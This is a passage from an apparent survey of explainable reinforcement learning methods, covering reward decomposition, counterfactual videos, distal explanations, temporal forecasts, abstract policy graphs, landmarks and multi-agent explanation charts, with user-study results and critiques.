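*GANterfactual-RL* notes that the method also needs an agent and a reward function designed for it. An agent trained on a single score has no separate reward parts to show the user. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) splits the value of a player's action into three parts: shots, how possession ends, and time with the ball in the attacking third of the pitch. The researchers set the weights by judgement. An analyst can change the weights afterwards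 and see how the ranking of actions changes, but the expected totals are still based on players following their original strategies.

### Reward bars and selected moments

Yael Septon and colleagues, in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether reward decomposition helps people work out an agent's priorities. In one study, 127 people judged four simulated cars, each rewarded differently for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right on a motorway. In the other, 159 people judged three Pacman agents. Participants saw moments chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, shown either as short videos or as still images with bar charts of the decomposed Q-values. For each pair of rewards, they then said which one the agent prioritised, or that it was indifferent between them.

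The bars improved people's answers significantly in both studies. HIGHLIGHTS made a significant difference only in Pacman, and only among people who watched videos. Averaged over all the agents, people who had the bars did about equally well with either choice of moments.

The choice of moments may matter more when an agent's priorities are close in value. The table shows how often people recognised that one car put speed (8 points) above lane changes (5 points), and that one Pacman agent narrowly preferred ghosts to ordinary pills.

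| What people saw | Car | Pacman |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments, video | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS, video | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments, bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS, bars | 55% | 31% |

These figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 55% runs from 41% to 69%. In Pacman, even the best result is no better than guessing among three answers.

The test also favoured the bars, because they display almost exactly what participants were asked about, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. In Pacman, a pill earns 1 point and a ghost at least 20, but pills are so numerous that an agent trained on these rewards concentrates on pills. Because the point values alone didn't show an agent's priorities, the researchers determined the correct answers by observing each agent's Q-values and actions over several games. The bars showed participants a sample of those same Q-values. Asking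 people to predict what the agents would do in new situations would have been a more independent test.

Participants answered questions better with the bars than with HIGHLIGHTS videos but were no more satisfied with them, which suggests they did not notice how much the bars helped.

### Watching the rejected action

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, show users what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Their program, COViz, simulates the agent taking its second-best action and then following its usual policy for seven steps, and shows the result alongside what the agent actually did. In a motorway driving simulation, the alternative car appears as a red rectangle that gradually separates from the original car. In two studies, people judged the cars' preferences more accurately when they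 saw both this video and reward bars than when they saw only one of them.

COViz uses seven-step videos as a compromise. A shorter video gives the two paths too little time to diverge, and in a longer one, later situations have more influence on the outcome. At the warehouse junction, seven steps would mislead the viewer. A left turn delivers an item after five steps and drains the battery after ten, so the video would end while the rejected left turn still looked better. COViz might even select this comparison for a summary, because it ranks comparisons much as DISAGREEMENTS does, by value estimates that already include the coming breakdown.

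### Actions that make later actions possible

When people explain an agent's behaviour, they often mention something it will do later. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) collected 240 explanations from 30 people who had watched agents play the strategy game StarCraft II. References to the future were the third most common element, after the agent's actions and features of the game. One participant wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could train soldiers. Psychologists call this pattern, in which A enables B and B causes C, an opportunity chain.

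A distal explanation names the later action, B. The program produces it as follows:

1. A designer draws a causal graph of which quantities each action affects and how they lead to rewards. In StarCraft, for example, barracks affect the number of soldiers, which affects how many enemy buildings the agent destroys.
2. The program fits a small decision tree to the agent's recorded choices.
3. To explain an action, it finds the conditions that lead to that action in the tree and keeps those that also lie on the action's path through the causal graph.
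4. A neural network that processes sequences predicts the later action from the agent's recent states and actions.
5. A template turns the result into a sentence.

When the agent trains a soldier instead of building barracks, the explanation given is that the agent has fewer than the optimal 18 soldiers, and that training another enables an attack to destroy enemy units and buildings, which is the goal. Explanations from an earlier causal method by the same group include the goal and the need for soldiers but not the attack.

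Ninety people then received no explanation, a causal explanation or a distal explanation in three scenarios built with StarCraft. They watched new situations and chose one of three actions or "I don't know". The table shows how often they were right.

| Scenario | None | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking an enemy base | 38% | 50–53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
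| Building something together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than causal explanations only in the joint building task. In that task, participants chose their own next action to support the agent, instead of predicting what it would do. Knowing what the agent was preparing for would help directly with that choice, though Madumal and colleagues leave the reason for the difference open.

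The explanations have two weaknesses. First, the claim that one action enables another rests on the designer's graph, because the network learns which action comes next along a chain in that graph. Nobody checks whether the agent could have attacked without the extra soldier. Second, the decision tree only imitates the policy. It predicted the agent's action 97% of the time in StarCraft, but 73% in a spacecraft-landing task and 68% for a walking robot. When the tree predicts a different action from the one the agent took, its conditions cannot explain the agent's choice.

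Madumal and colleagues drew all their causal graphs by hand and acknowledge that this may be infeasible in larger environments. Saulières lists later methods that learn the graph from the agent's interactions, including one that needs no prior knowledge of the causal structure. A learned graph still needs variables that mean something to the user. If a robot works directly from camera images, someone first has to define variables such as "soldiers" or "blocked aisle".

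### A forecast for every future step

A distal explanation does not specify when the later action will happen, and a Q-value does not show when rewards will arrive. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can collect four coins worth 1 point each on successive steps, or a treasure worth 4 points at the end of another path. With γ = 0.95, the Q-values are 3.52 and 3.26, which do not show how different the two futures are. The researchers changed the agent's network to output a separate expected reward for each of the next 40 steps, plus one for all later steps combined. These outputs add up to the Q-value.

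Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, developed a method that also forecasts events. They tested it on a taxi that must pick up a passenger and reach a destination before its fuel runs out. Each move uses one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of failing because of traffic. The designer lists the events that matter to the user, such as picking up the passenger, refuelling or running out. For each event, the explanation gives

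P_h(s, a) = the probability that the event happens on the h-th step, if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy

Counting events in recordings of the agent would not be enough, because the agent seldom takes the actions it considers worse, and a user may ask about exactly those. The program therefore learns from an agent that explores more widely, and it learns running totals. T_h(s, a) is the expected number of times the event happens within the first h steps. Whenever the taxi moves from s to a new state s′, the program adjusts T_h(s, a) towards

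(1 if the event has just happened, otherwise 0) + T_{h−1}(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the policy to be explained would choose in s′. The total for one step depends only on what has just happened, the total for two steps builds on the total for one, and so on. (The full method also allows for discounting.) Subtraction then gives the forecast:

P_h = T_h − T_{h−1}

If the totals for a drop-off within four, five and six steps are 0, 0.8 and 0.95, the taxi has an 80% chance of dropping off the passenger on the fifth step and a 15% chance on the sixth.

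Ruggeri and colleagues compared forecasts for two states that differed only in fuel. With 10 units, the taxi would probably pick up the passenger around steps 4 to 5 and finish the trip around steps 9 to 10. With 9 units, it would probably refuel first, pick up the passenger at about step 18 or later and finish between steps 23 and 29. Comparing the forecasts shows that the threshold for refuelling first lies between 9 and 10 units, which neither Q-value would show. The 10-unit forecast also includes a small probability of refuelling, because the taxi changes its plan if it meets traffic early.

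The program explains why the agent rejected an action by comparing the forecasts for two actions. In another state, going south would probably complete the trip in about seven steps, with a roughly 50% chance of running out of fuel. Going east would mean refuelling first. The combined risk of running out was similar on both routes, so the agent chose south because the eastern route required extra moves and refuelling. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that designers could also use such charts to adjust the rewards, for example to make the taxi refuel more cautiously.

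The two methods can give different forecasts for the same robot. The method of Towers and colleagues uses the estimates that the agent relies on to choose its actions, while the taxi method trains separate predictors on what happens in the environment. If the warehouse robot wrongly estimates that it has enough charge, the first method shows the delivery the robot predicts, and the second shows the breakdown that will probably happen. A user needs the first forecast to understand why the robot turned left and the second to decide whether to stop it.

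Towers and colleagues had to retrain existing agents to produce their forecasts. The retrained agents scored about as well as the originals, for example 399 against 387 in Breakout, but agents with similar scores can behave differently.

### What happens to forecasts over longer horizons

A forecast covers a limited number of steps. If rewards arrive at a steady rate, the share of the Q-value that lies beyond the first H steps is γᴴ. With γ = 0.9 and 30 steps, the chart leaves out 4% of the value. With the γ of 0.99 that Towers and colleagues used, 67% lies beyond their 40 steps, and a single number represents all of it. They suggest grouping steps to extend the forecast. With five steps in each group, the same number of outputs covers 200 steps and leaves 13% of the value beyond the end, but the user no longer knows on which of the five steps a reward will arrive.

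Forecasts are also less precise about when distant events will happen. In Space Invaders, the forecast placed the next two rewards clearly, at about 6 and 15 steps, but spread the fourth over steps 30 to 40. Suppose the warehouse robot is 100 moves from a delivery and each move has a 10% chance of failing and needing another try. The robot will certainly deliver the item, but the chance of delivery on any particular step is never more than 11%. A chart of these chances would show a row of low bars, which a user could mistake for doubt about whether the item will arrive. A running total would avoid this by showing that the item will almost certainly arrive within 120 steps.

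A forecast of each event's probability at each step doesn't show which events occur together, even if the probabilities are exact. Suppose a chart gives a 50% chance of recharging on step 3, a 50% chance of a delivery on step 5 and a 50% chance of one on step 15. The robot may recharge only in runs where it delivers late, or only in runs where it delivers early, and both policies produce the same chart. A complete trajectory shows which events occur in the same run. Saulières describes a method that shows the best, worst and most probable futures, although three trajectories cover very little of what may happen over a long horizon.

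The taxi environment was small enough for Ruggeri and colleagues to check their forecasts against exact calculations. The errors were tiny on average, but the largest errors in the predicted probabilities were between 0.12 and 0.28 for actions the policy chose, and reached 0.78 for actions it rejected. Answers to "why not?" depend on the forecasts for rejected actions, so they could occasionally be badly wrong.

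The charts were not tested on people. The closest evidence comes from the Ms. Pacman experiment by Towers and colleagues, in which people tried to identify agents' goals from 40-step reward forecasts. Only 9 of 100 participants got at least three of four goals right, compared with 44 when using videos of similar situations. Participants rated the forecasts the hardest to understand of the four explanations. Named events such as "refuels" may be easier to follow than amounts of reward, since users would not need to know how the designer scores each event.

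### From single answers to the whole policy

Every method here explains one action in one state, and the user has to combine the explanations. The taxi charts made the fuel threshold obvious because the researchers had picked two states on either side of it. A user who asked about 5 and 15 units would learn only that the strategy changes somewhere in between. They could locate the threshold with a few more charts by halving the gap each time, but the result would apply to only one position of the taxi, since a taxi further from its passenger needs more fuel.

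The taxi has 1,050 states on a 5-by-5 grid with 21 fuel levels and the passenger either waiting or on board, and each state has its own chart. Septon and colleagues kept the number of charts manageable by attaching reward bars to only five or eight selected moments, but the user still has to work out where one strategy replaces another.

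## Compressing a policy into abstract states, subgoals and rules

The taxi treats many of its states alike. It heads for the passenger if it has enough fuel and refuels first if it does not. A summary can treat each group of similar states as one, called an abstract state. A program that finds these groups can describe the whole policy at once, so users don't have to combine explanations of single decisions.

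### Building a graph from recorded behaviour

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced abstract policy graphs. Each node is an abstract state together with the action the agent takes there, and each arrow gives the probability that this action leads to another abstract state. The program needs the policy, the agent's estimates of how much future reward each state is worth, and a record of transitions (a state, an action and the state that followed). It describes states by yes-or-no features, such as "carrying an item", and works as follows:

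1. It discards transitions in which the agent did something its present policy would not do, such as trial moves from early training. It sorts the rest into one group per action.
2. Within each group, it scores how strongly each feature affects the value of the states.
3. It finds the highest score in any group and splits that group into states with the feature and states without it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no score exceeds a threshold.
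5. For every group, it counts where the transitions that start there end up, and turns the counts into probabilities.

The score in step 2 is

importance = |V₁ − V₀| × √(p₁p₀)

where V₁ and V₀ are the average values of the states with and without the feature, and p₁ and p₀ are their shares of the group. Suppose the warehouse robot carries an item in 20% of the states where it drives forward. These states are worth 8 on average and the others 3, so the importance of carrying an item is 5 × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 2. Half the states lie in even-numbered aisles and are worth 4.1, while those in odd-numbered aisles are worth 3.9, so the aisle's number scores 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. With a threshold of 1, the program splits the group by whether the robot is carrying something and ignores the aisle number.

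Rare features get low importance scores even when they have a large effect on the value. If a leaking battery lowers the value by 8 points but occurs in only 1% of the group's states, its importance is 8 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.8. The program would merge those states with the ordinary ones, so the graph would no longer show the emergency.

The running time is O(|F|²·samples), where |F| is the number of features and "samples" is the number of recorded transitions. Each split permanently fixes one feature, so a transition goes through at most |F| splits, and the program scores |F| features again after each one. With 30 features, this is about 900 operations per transition, even though 30 features allow a billion states.

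Topin and Veloso tested the program on an invented manufacturing task, in which an agent makes a product from parts that may themselves require other parts. Each item adds one feature, which doubles the number of states. Between the smallest version, with 32 states, and the largest, with 1,073,741,824, the graph grew more slowly than the number of items. They conclude that the graph's size depends more on how many actions the task takes than on how many states it has. They kept the expected number of actions close to twice the number of items, so the task became only about six times longer while the number of states grew 33-million-fold.

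The program's input grew with the number of states, however. The record of transitions always covered half the states in which the product was still unfinished, or about 268 million transitions in the largest version. A smaller record may be enough. In a version with 32,768 states, the program correctly classified features as important or unimportant more than 93% of the time when the record covered only a tenth of the unfinished states.

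The researchers also used the graph to predict which action the agent would take several steps later. The predictions were consistently correct when nothing in the task depended on chance. When chance decided whether making an item used up its parts, accuracy fell gradually as the number of steps increased. All the policies were deterministic, meaning they always chose the same action in the same state. The study had no human participants.

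### What merging gets wrong

Predictions become less accurate over several steps because the graph treats the next abstract state as depending only on the current one. This assumption can be false even when every count in the graph is correct.

Suppose a room has a door on the left and a door on the right, and robots always enter by one and leave by the other. All of them are driving forward, and if both journeys have the same value, the direction of travel has an importance of zero. The program therefore merges all these states into a single "room" node. If half the robots come from each side, the arrows out of the node show a 50% chance of leaving by each door.

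Half of all departures do go through each door, but the graph gives a robot that enters from the left-hand corridor a 50% chance of going back there, and no robot ever turns back. The error would be much larger in a row of ten such rooms if a designer grouped states purely by location. Every robot drives straight through, yet the graph would give that journey a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. Users would think that the robots wander about at random.

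Splitting the node by entrance removes the error but makes the graph larger. This room needs two nodes, and a room with four doors needs four. If a robot's exit also depended on the door it used in the previous room, the four-door room could need 16. Long tasks are likely to contain more of these dependencies on the past, so a graph that stays small as the horizon grows may omit them. Designers can check for this by counting three-node sequences in the recordings and comparing them with the graph's predictions. Here the unsplit graph predicts that half the robots from the left will turn back, but none do in the recordings.

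Grouping states differently could avoid some of these mergers. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* groups states by how closely the policy's paths connect them, instead of by action, and then picks out strategic states. This could keep the two directions apart, because the policy never leads a robot from one to the other inside the room.

### Choosing the size of the graph and labelling its nodes

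The nodes in Topin and Veloso's graphs have numbers instead of names. *CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) labels the nodes in words and lets users choose how many there are.

CAPS starts from no more than 500 recorded steps. It scatters artificial data points evenly among the real ones and trains a decision tree to tell them apart. Branches that contain mostly real data mark out clusters of similar states, and each cluster becomes a node. Cutting the tree at a lower or higher level gives a more or less detailed graph of the same policy. For users who do not want to choose, CAPS selects the level that minimises

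value error + average action entropy + α × number of nodes

The value error measures how badly the arrows account for the change in value from one node to the next, and the action entropy measures how mixed the agent's actions are within a node. Suppose a four-node graph has a value error of 0.9 and an entropy of 0.8, and an eight-node graph has 0.5 for both. With a penalty of α = 0.1 per node, the totals are 2.1 and 1.8, so CAPS selects eight nodes. With α = 0.2, they are 2.5 and 2.6, so it selects four. The "optimal" size therefore depends on the penalty the designer sets.

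CAPS builds the labels from predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the state that the user writes in advance. It includes a predicate in a node's label if the predicate is true of more than a certain share of the node's states. It joins two predicates with "and" if they tend to occur together, and otherwise with "or". In one example, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, a label describes the pole as upright or steadying to the right while the cart moves right in the middle of the track. A label can be false of some of the states in its node. If the required share were 70%, "battery charged" could describe a node in which a quarter of the states have a low battery.

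McCalmon and colleagues tested the graphs on 120 people recruited online. The agent drove a car that is too weak to climb a hill directly and must build momentum by rolling back and forth. Participants saw a picture of the car, chose the node that matched it, were told the right answer, and then chose the agent's next action from three options. The comparison included Topin and Veloso's graphs and an older method by Zahavy and colleagues that illustrates each node with pictures.

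| Graph | Right node | Right action | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3% | – |
| Numbered nodes | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Nodes with pictures | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS, with written labels | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's abstract reports 80% for CAPS, but that figure comes from the 20 people who took longest to answer. The figure for all participants was 70%, still far above the alternatives. People without a graph did much worse than guessing, probably because they expected the car to accelerate straight towards the flag.

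Much of the advantage came from finding the right node on the graph. Of the 36 CAPS answers with the right node, 32 also had the right action. But the researchers picked the three test pictures by hand. The other graphs also had no text, so the experiment mainly compares labelled graphs with unlabelled ones, rather than different ways of grouping states. Participants had to predict only one action ahead, although the main reason to draw a graph is to show what happens over several steps. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) later extended the method with abstractions for counterfactual questions.

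Graphs are less common than trees in this kind of work. Saulières's survey of papers up to 2024 lists nine that convert an existing policy into a graph and 17 that convert one into a decision tree.

### Subgoals that every successful episode reaches

A graph includes every kind of situation that the policy distinguishes, even those that a particular episode never reaches. In *TLdR*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2020) propose reporting only the policy's landmarks, which are the facts that become true at some point in every successful episode, and the order in which they become true. In their example, a digital assistant plans a traveller's route to a flight, with alternatives for delays and traffic. The full policy has many branches, but the summary only tells the traveller to get to the station, then the shuttle stop, then the airport, then gate 10, and then board.

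A fact is a landmark if deleting every state in which it is true would leave the agent unable to reach the goal. If the warehouse robot cannot complete an order without carrying item A at some point, "carrying item A" is a landmark. Recharging is not a landmark, because the robot can complete some orders without it.

Sreedharan and colleagues' program does this by turning the policy into a simpler planning problem. Each state the policy can reach becomes an action. That action is available once all the facts of the state are true, and it adds every new fact that may follow. The program ignores facts that stop being true, so it can use existing tools for finding landmarks in plans. The researchers proved that every landmark found this way is correct, but the program may miss some. A larger version of the planning problem, with a separate action for every possible outcome, would reveal them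 all.

The test problems were standard planning problems that involve chance. Task landmarks are facts that any policy must make true, and policy landmarks also include those specific to the given policy. The table gives averages over four or five problems of each type and leaves out facts in the starting state or the goal.

| Type of problem | Reachable states | Policy landmarks | Task landmarks |
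|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding blocks | 104.8 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| Elevators | 13.2 | 7 | 4 |
| Tyre changes | 13.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Tyre changes on a triangular road network | 3,973 | 6.25 | 0 |

Landmarks shorten large, branching policies most because they omit what varies between one unavoidable stage and the next. If the robot can reach item A by many routes, no cell on those routes is a landmark, and enlarging the floor adds no landmarks. If the 11 million paths that random delays can produce over 50 steps differed only in where the robot waited, they would all share the same few landmarks.

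Without that variation, the advantage disappears. If an agent always passes through the same 50 states, every fact along the way is a landmark. For the elevators, there were more than half as many landmarks as states. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the task's landmarks when little depends on chance, and adding the policy's landmarks if the user wants more detail.

Too much variation is also a problem, because a single exception disqualifies a fact as a landmark. If the robot recharges in 99 of 100 successful episodes, recharging is not a landmark, so the list can leave out behaviour a user would see almost every day. Sreedharan and colleagues show that "either-or" landmarks, such as arriving at one shuttle gate or the other, can fill these gaps, although their program reports only single facts. Enough either-or landmarks could describe every reachable state, but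 the summary would then be as complicated as the policy.

Landmarks describe only successful episodes, so users can't tell from them how often the agent fails. A robot that strands itself in 40% of episodes can have the same landmarks as one that does so in 1%. The traveller's list also doesn't include what to do if the train is cancelled. Users can ask for more detail by choosing two landmarks, and the program then searches for others between them.

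To test whether people think in these terms, a study asked participants to read about a policy for travelling to the airport or delivering a package, then pick four of 13 facts to include in a summary. Among the 41 people who answered two comprehension questions correctly, 125 of 164 choices (76.2%) were landmarks, compared with the 38% to 46% expected from random choices. So people consider landmarks worth mentioning, but the study did not test whether someone who reads them can predict what the agent will do.

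Gyevnar and Towers noted that researchers have no agreed way to establish an agent's actual subgoal. Policy landmarks are defined precisely enough to compute, but an agent need not be aiming for them. If the only route to the packing station goes past the charger, "next to the charger" is a landmark even when the robot doesn't need to recharge. Planning programs used landmarks to guide their search long before researchers used them to summarise policies, and *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (Chan, Roberts and Nau, 2025) continues that line of work. If an agent chose its actions to reach landmarks, a list of them would also describe its aims. *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) extends the idea to teams by finding separate landmarks for each strategy a team might follow.

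### Asking when the agent does something

Graphs and landmarks give every user the same overview. In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) instead let people ask the robot questions such as "When do you go to the charger?" Their system can describe both controllers made of hand-written conditions and reinforcement learning policies, including those computed by neural networks.

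To answer, the program collects the states in which the policy takes that action and describes each one by a list of predicates. Suppose there are three predicates and the robot heads for the charger in these combinations only:

| Battery low | Carrying an item | Charger free |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no |
| yes | no | yes |
| yes | yes | yes |

Boolean minimisation, a technique from circuit design, shortens such a table by merging rows that differ in only one predicate. In the top two rows, the robot goes to the charger whether or not it is free, so they merge into "battery low and carrying nothing". The bottom two rows differ only in whether the robot is carrying an item, so they merge into "battery low and charger free". No further merging is possible, so the answer is "I go to the charger when my battery is low and either I am carrying nothing or the charger is free."

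In the one remaining low-battery combination, the robot is carrying an item and the charger is occupied. If this never came up in the recordings, the program could count it as a "yes" or a "no". Counting it as a "yes" shortens the answer to "when my battery is low", which is easier to remember but also covers a situation in which nobody has observed the robot.

The number of possible rows doubles with each predicate, from 8 with three predicates to about a million with 20. Usually only some of the combinations occur, and many of them merge. In the worst case, none merge. For example, if the robot acted whenever an odd number of predicates were true, changing any one predicate would make the number even, so no two rows where it acted would differ in just one predicate, and none could merge. With 20 predicates, the shortest answer of this kind would list 524,288 combinations, even though the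 rule can be stated in one short sentence.

Exceptions cause more trouble in practice. McCalmon and colleagues used Hayes and Shah's method of describing groups of states to label the nodes for the agent that balances a pole. One node got no description, and another got only "cart is moving left". The method kept a predicate only if it was true of every state in the node, so one unusual state could remove it. CAPS avoids empty labels by accepting predicates that are usually true. This makes its labels more informative but less faithful, since they no longer hold for every state they describe.

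### Following a rule instead of reading it

Siu and colleagues found that people often misjudge what a set of logical rules allows, but people may still be able to follow a rule one decision at a time. Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021) tested this in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* by giving people flowcharts of a policy and measuring whether their own decisions improved.

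Participants guided a monkey up a tree along one of six routes. Each route had three steps with hidden rewards or losses, and there were 12 hidden amounts in all. Looking at one cost a dollar, so a good player had to decide which to check and when to stop looking. The researchers computed the best policy for these decisions, which by their count has to cover more than 16 million states, and turned it into a flowchart as follows:

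1. They recorded 64 demonstrations of the policy and described them with 14,206 predicates, which a program had generated from 41 basic ones.
2. The program sorted the demonstrations into clusters with similar predicates and looked for a short logical formula that fitted them.
3. It simulated the formula as a policy. If the formula earned at least about 70% of the original policy's reward, the program accepted it.
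4. Otherwise, it dropped the cluster that the predicates described worst and tried again with the rest.
5. The researchers translated the result into questions by hand and refined the wording in pilot studies.

For trees with the largest rewards and losses at the top, the flowchart's instructions were to check the top positions until finding a 48, then stop and go there. The table shows average scores for the computed policies and median scores for the participants.

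| Where rewards vary most | Best policy | Flowchart, followed exactly | People without it | People with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 39.97 | 39.17 | 33.25 | 36.80 |
| First step | 30.14 | 28.47 | 22.85 | 24.45 |
| Equally at every step | 9.33 | 7.03 | 4.00 | 6.20 |

The improvement was statistically significant when rewards varied most at the last step and when they varied equally across steps, but not when they varied most at the first step. Skirzyński and colleagues think that people naturally look at immediate rewards, which left less room for the flowchart to help. In a fourth experiment, flowcharts improved people's decisions more than feedback that told them after each decision whether they had chosen well.

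Participants did not always follow the flowcharts, even with the instructions in front of them. The median share of clicks that agreed with the chart was 74%, 66% and 54% in the three kinds of tree, compared with 47%, 45% and 34% among people without it. Some of that gap reflects the incentives, because people with a flowchart earned a bonus for following it, while the others earned one for their score. Agreement was lowest with the most complicated chart, although participants in that experiment had extensive training and took 51 minutes on average. The researchers also excluded 30 of that experiment's 149 recruits, who had needed four or more attempts at a quiz.

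These experiments show that a few questions can convey enough of a very large policy for ordinary people to benefit from it. But the routes had only three steps, and the flowcharts only approximated the original policy. When rewards varied equally, following the flowchart earned three-quarters as much as following the policy it came from. This loss is acceptable when the goal is to help people decide. But a worker who needs to predict what an existing robot will do may be surprised by behaviour in a cluster that the program dropped.

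### Who chooses the predicates

All these summaries depend on a vocabulary that someone has chosen. In CAPS, the user writes the predicates. Hayes and Shah relied on the robot's operators to mark the important variables and functions in its program, and Skirzyński and colleagues built their vocabulary themselves. For landmarks, the facts come from whoever wrote the planning model. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that different people need different facts. An engineer who maintains a planetary rover would want to know about its fuel and engines, while a geologist would care about the samples it collects.

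The policy may also depend on a feature that no predicate describes. Suppose the warehouse robot goes to the charger when its battery is low, except in the ten minutes before a shift change, when it keeps working. The battery is low in 100 of the 1,000 recorded states. The robot heads for the charger in 70 of these and keeps working in the other 30. Without a predicate for the time of day, the 70 states look the same as the 30.

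A graph built on these predicates would show a low-battery node with a 70% chance of recharging, so a user would mistake the robot's regular behaviour for random behaviour. Boolean minimisation would find no exact condition, since the same combination of predicates leads to both actions. The flowchart program might drop the 30 exceptions and produce the rule "recharge when the battery is low".

That rule matches the robot's action in 970 of the 1,000 states. But it is wrong in 30 of the 100 states where the battery is low, which are the ones the user wanted to know about. A designer can detect the problem by measuring accuracy separately for each combination of predicates. If the same combination regularly leads to different actions and the policy does not choose at random, a predicate is missing. The designer can then search the robot's other data for something that separates the 70 low-battery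 states where the rule is right from the 30 where it is wrong, and in this case would find the clock.

CAPS groups the states before it applies the user's predicates, so a poor choice of predicates can make the labels less informative but doesn't change the groups or arrows. For example, if the robot's state includes the time, the graph may contain two nodes labelled "battery low", one leading to the charger and the other back to work. The user can't tell from the labels why the robot behaves differently in the two cases, but can see that the labels leave something out.

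Users choose predicates for things they already expect to matter. If a robot slows down because it mistakes reflections on a wet floor for obstacles, few people would think to include "floor is shiny" in the list, so the summary would omit the cause. Automatically generated predicates, like the features that Francès and colleagues' program found for grids, reduce this dependence on human foresight. But those features described a policy that the program itself had produced, and a trained network may rely on combinations of inputs that have no everyday name.

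## Explaining several agents that act together

A warehouse may run dozens of robots at once, and a full description of the situation then has to cover all of them. If six predicates describe each robot, one robot can be in 2⁶ = 64 abstract states, and three robots can be in

64³ = 2¹⁸ = 262,144

joint abstract states. A fourth robot raises the number to about 17 million.

A trained team visits only a small part of the possible joint states. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) trained teams for three simulated tasks and counted the joint abstract states that appeared in recordings. In one task, robots rescue victims, fight fires and clear obstacles; in another, they deliver items in a warehouse; and in the third, they forage for food on a grid.

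| Task | Agents | Joint states reached |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 3 | 63 |
| Rescue | 4 | 732 |
| Rescue | 5 | 839 |
| Warehouse | 2 | 8 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 16 |
| Warehouse | 19 | 114 |
| Foraging | 2 | 5 |
| Foraging | 4 | 15 |
| Foraging | 9 | 482 |

The team of three rescue robots, with six predicates each, reached 63 of its 262,144 possible states. The number of robots only partly explains how many states a team reaches, since 19 warehouse robots reached far fewer joint states than four rescue robots. Adding a fifth rescue robot increased the count by only 15%, while in foraging each extra agent nearly doubled it on average. The comparison is rough because the rescue task probably also became longer when the team grew from three robots to four, as the most likely path to the goal went from 8 states to 23. The recordings may also have missed some rare joint states.

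The number of entries in an explanation also depends on how the robots interact. Suppose two robots have ten abstract states each. If they always move in step, only ten combinations occur. If they work independently, all 100 may occur, but two separate descriptions of ten states cover everything. Teams are harder to explain when the combinations vary and also affect what the robots do, for example when one robot gives way at a crossing only if the other is carrying something fragile. With ten states per robot, describing five independent robots takes 50 entries, while describing five that all depend on one another could take up to 100,000.

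### A chart of who does what

Boggess and colleagues summarise a team by its most probable course of action. Their program works as follows:

1. It records the trained team and describes each robot's states by predicates that the user has specified.
2. It counts how often each joint action leads from one joint state to another, which gives an abstract policy graph for the whole team.
3. It finds the most probable path from the starting state to one in which all the tasks are complete.
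4. It follows that path and adds a column to a chart whenever the team completes a task, with an entry for every robot that took part.

For step 3, the program gives each arrow a length of −log p, where p is the arrow's probability. Adding lengths is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable path is also the shortest, and a standard route-finding algorithm can find it. For example, a path with steps of probability 0.9 and 0.5 has a length of 0.80 (using natural logarithms) and a probability of 45%, while a path with steps of 0.7 and 0.6 has a length of 0.87 and a probability of 42%.

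In the rescue example with a drone and two ground robots, the graph has 63 states and 577 transitions. The chart reduces it to this:

| Robot | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Rescues victim | | Fights fire |
| Ground robot 1 | | Removes obstacle | |
| Ground robot 2 | Rescues victim | Removes obstacle | |

The most likely path becomes less probable as episodes get longer, and it may not show the most common order of tasks. Suppose the team removes the obstacle first in 70% of episodes, taking one of seven paths that each have a probability of 10%. In the other 30%, it rescues the victim first, always by the same path. The program picks that path, so the chart shows the less common order. A designer could avoid this by adding up the probabilities of all paths with the same order of tasks before choosing an order to show.

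Boggess and colleagues tested the charts on 116 people, comparing them with animations of the same path. Participants answered 1.8 out of 2 questions correctly on average with a chart and 0.9 with an animation. Since the path was the same, the difference must come from the presentation. Viewers of an animation have to notice and remember which robots are present when a task ends, while the chart keeps that information visible. As with other explanations, the ratings differed less than the answers. People rated the chart significantly higher only for completeness.

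One sample question asked which robots were required to remove an obstacle. A chart based on a single path shows which pair removed it on that path, but a different pair might remove it in other episodes, so someone could read the chart correctly and still be wrong about which robots are required.

### Asking about one robot in a team

Users can also ask the program when a robot does something, why it does not, or what it does in a given situation. Boggess and colleagues began with Hayes and Shah's method, which collects the relevant states and shortens their description by Boolean minimisation. For the question of when the drone rescues the victim, the method produced the answer that the drone detects the victim and ground robot 1 does not detect the fire, or the drone detects the victim and ground robot 1 does not detect the obstacle. The fire and the obstacle are irrelevant to the rescue,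 and the answer leaves out that the drone needs a ground robot's help.

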